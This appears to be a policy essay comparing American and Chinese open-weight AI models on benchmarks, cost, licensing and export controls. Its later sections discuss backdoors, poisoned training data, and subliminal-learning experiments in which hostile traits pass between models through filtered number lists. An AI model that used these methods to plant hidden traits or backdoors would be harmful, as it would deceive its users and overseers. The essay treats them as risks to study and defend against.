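The research firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an "Intelligence Index". *키미 K3.1 프로* (송, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the version in use until late October 2026, two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) then introduced a new version, in which 60 per cent of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers. Kimi fell to 46 while Astra rose to 57, and the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also covers different subjects, so Kimi's lower score doesn't prove that Moonshot had trained it to do well on public tests. But buyers should give more weight to tests that developers can't prepare for.

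Kimi was still the best open-weight model on the new index. The best models with weights already available to download were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which are also Chinese. American developers have been behind for some time. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it was the strongest American open-weight model but scored below DeepSeek and Qwen, according to an analysis quoted by Willison (2025). Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra became the leading American open-weight model in May 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026).

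Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August, and the start-up Reflection launched an open model in October with more than 40 partners, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that both companies are courting finance firms. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. CNA's *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* reports an Amazon vice-president's claim that no American company with Amazon's reputation offered an open-weight model. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia have also released open-weight models.

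The table compares three American models with Kimi. The index changed between these dates, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Score | Price or licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 46 on the October 2026 index | $2.11 per test task on the previous version |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 48 on the May 2026 index | Nvidia's licence allows commercial use |
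| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion (5 billion) | Below DeepSeek-R1-0528 (59) and Qwen3 235B (64) in August 2025 | Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | Only Amazon's own tests at launch | $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens; the licence allows commercial use under a use policy |

Amazon claims that Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on the company's internal coding test but trails the best closed models, according to Business Standard. Ergo's token prices are low, but buyers need to compare the cost of a finished task, because a model with half the price per token saves nothing if it uses twice as many tokens. Kimi's answers are long, which adds to its cost per task.

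Size also matters to anyone who wants to run a model on an isolated server. Even at four bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1.4 terabytes, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That is more than twice the memory of eight H100 chips. Ergo would need about 550 gigabytes, which would just fit on those chips. A smaller American model may be good enough for summarising public documents, and the utility in the earlier example could switch with little loss.

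### Public money and the safe-harbour proposal

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading open models "founded on American values". It proposed giving researchers and start-ups better access to computing power, but left each developer to decide whether to publish its weights. The next month Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project (the letters stand for American Truly Open Models), which called for American laboratories with at least 10,000 advanced chips each to build open models. At $2 per chip-hour, one such laboratory would spend about

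10,000 × 8,760 × $2 = $175 million

a year on computing. Ai2's main award for open models, also from August 2025, was $152 million in total, about half of it from the National Science Foundation and half from Nvidia. The European Union's OpenEuroLLM project has a budget of €37.4 million.

Nvidia can spend far more. In November 2026 it told investors that it had committed more than $100 billion over five years to its own data centres and cloud capacity, and that a growing share would support training open models, according to Mint. It plans to release the first Nemotron 4 model in early 2027. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so it has a lasting reason to fund them. But a government that relies on that funding is exposed to changes in Nvidia's strategy.

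The House committees want a national initiative that would offer American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and government customers. They also want these developers to have "lawful access to American frontier models for training", so a start-up could legally do what the committees accuse Moonshot of doing illegally. This could help American open models catch up quickly, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have to let smaller rivals copy some of their most expensive work. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that both companies also favour closer scrutiny of open-weight models and stand to benefit from it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a developer can't revoke access to published weights or update their safeguards, which is true of Ergo as well as Kimi.

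The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that Congress protect leading laboratories from antitrust law if they agree to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The laboratories want this protection so they can cooperate against threats such as distillation. Some companies now build on Qwen because they expect new versions, and a schedule would let them expect the same of American models. Hosting companies could also compete to serve the American models, and such competition is a large part of why Chinese models are cheap. However, the laboratories might release models too weak to attract users, so the law would have to define "capable".

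An American or European model released only as weights would also leave users unable to audit its training. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives up to 6 points for a model's availability and up to 12 for transparency about its training, which is a sensible balance for this purpose. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b's weights but not its training data. Nvidia provides data sets and training recipes with Nemotron, according to *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026). A government that pays for a model can ask for at least as much, and could also require saved checkpoints and a record of the data order in exchange for public computing time.

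### What American or European origin adds

An American developer is much less likely than Alibaba to receive a secret order from Beijing, and much better placed to refuse one. For an American defence contractor, this is a strong reason to prefer Ergo to Qwen, even if Qwen writes slightly better code. To tamper with an American model, Beijing would have to recruit an employee or poison the training data.

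American courts can also compel an American company to hand over training records, and prosecutors can charge an employee who plants a backdoor. These powers help more with deterrence and investigation than with compensation, because Apache 2.0 disclaims warranties, as DeepSeek's MIT licence does. A buyer who wants compensation needs a contract. Access to the developer may be more useful in practice. If Ergo tried to upload a file to an unknown server, an American agency could ask Amazon's engineers which training environment had caused that behaviour. Cohere asked a similar question about Qwen and still had no answer in mid-November.

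Choosing an American or European model does little to protect against poisoned data, since Amazon and Alibaba can both collect the same poisoned web page. Employees can also tamper with a model without any state's involvement. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the change was crude. An employee who altered a few hundred coding examples before training would be much harder to catch.

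A model labeled American may also contain undisclosed foreign components, as Composer 2 did. Some developers disclose them, as Nvidia did when it published data for its 2025 Llama-Nemotron models that included answers written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen. If officials read "developed using DeepSeek" broadly, the removal order could exclude an American substitute because its maker disclosed such data, while a competitor that kept similar data secret stayed on the approved list.

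### Subliminal learning and the shared base

Whether those answers could carry a hidden trait depends partly on the model that learns from them. In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues published the first experiments on subliminal learning, which, like the cat experiment described earlier, used lists of numbers. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

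Models also passed on more worrying traits. The researchers took a model that had become hostile after training on insecure code, had it generate numbers, and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for models trained on numbers from a normal model.

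The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different bases. Training a Qwen model on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably give it GPT-4.1 nano's preferences. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began training from the same random weights, could influence each other.

The researchers also proved a simplified version of the result. Suppose two models start from the same weights, and training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. If *J* contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

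Δ · (*η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

so the step can't take the student away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. If the student started from different weights, the same position in the two models would mean different things, and the proof would not apply.

This is fairly reassuring about Olmo 3, which learned from an Alibaba model's answers but started from Ai2's own random weights. It is less reassuring about MAI-DS-R1, because Microsoft retrained R1 partly on R1's own answers. A start-up that adapts Qwen using text from another Qwen model may be in the same position as Microsoft. The original experiments measured general preferences and hostility, so they are weaker evidence about a backdoor with a rare trigger.

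A model can learn another model's habits from text that shows them, even if the two models have different bases. The Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers showed R1's coding biases, although Meta had trained the base. Buyers should therefore ask which models generated the training data as well as which base the supplier used, and worry most when those models and the base come from the same family.

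### Licences and export limits

Depending on Chinese open-weight models would be a problem even if none had hidden flaws, because their developers can tighten the terms for later models or withhold the weights. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which requires little more than a copyright notice. That July, Moonshot required the largest commercial users of Kimi K2 to display the model's name. By July 2026, it required larger companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to negotiate a separate agreement. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model for its own paid service. Alibaba published the weights of the top Qwen 3.8 models, but followed Moonshot in seeking a share of outside hosts' revenue.

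The House Homeland Security Committee considers this part of a strategy, and cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". It also reports that the developers are making heavy losses, which would push any company to charge more. American licences have conditions too. For example, Meta has long required companies with over 700 million monthly users to get permission to use Llama. New terms don't affect copies that people already hold under the MIT licence, so the danger is mainly to customers who need the next version.

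Beijing might also stop the next version from leaving China. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Ministry spent a month discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). On 16 October, the ministry proposed export licences for the core technology of advanced models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three tests, any one of which would bring a model under the rules: at least 10²⁶ operations in training, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, but Kimi K3 and three others passed the second.

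The draft is milder than that sounds. It exempts technology that is already public and provides for simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that exporters had to register immediately and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so by 22 October. On 5 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the parameter threshold. So Beijing had not stopped open-weight releases by then, although it had created a means of doing so.

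The draft also does not restrict foreign use of Chinese apps and APIs. If Beijing later refused licences for weights, foreigners who wanted the newest Chinese models would have to send their prompts to the developers' services and lose the protections of self-hosting.

### Countries that must choose between suppliers

For most governments, an American model is foreign too. The order that cut off foreign customers' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that they can lose a closed American service. Downloaded weights, whether American or Chinese, avoid this particular risk. Beijing has similar worries about foreign technology. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, suggests that the Chinese Communist Party may fear both losing access in a crisis and behaviour that a developer could trigger.

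China is courting these governments with open weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that 29 countries became founding members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July. It also quotes a Chinese law professor who expects recipients to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that accompany the models. Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Qwen. Singapore is rich and has close ties to Washington, so its choice suggests that Qwen's appeal goes beyond price or politics. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) points out that Indian companies building on DeepSeek or Qwen now face uncertainty about future releases.

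Europe has Mistral and the Apertus project, but most countries have no comparable developer. They could train their own models, though just repeating the larger Apertus training run would cost about $9 million in computing, plus the cost of staff, data and failed attempts. The resulting model would probably be much weaker than Kimi. That might not matter to a tax office that needs a model to sort letters, but a country that needs a strong coding model will usually have to adapt a foreign one.

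The tax office can still use the rivalry between its suppliers. If Qwen writes its code and Nemotron reviews it, a flaw planted by Alibaba has to get past a model that Alibaba doesn't control. The American and Chinese governments are unlikely to coordinate their backdoors. The two models may still miss the same flaws, especially if they were trained on the same poisoned pages or on each other's answers, so a programmer should also review the most sensitive code. Keeping tested copies of both models would also let the tax office continue its work if either country stopped publishing new weights.
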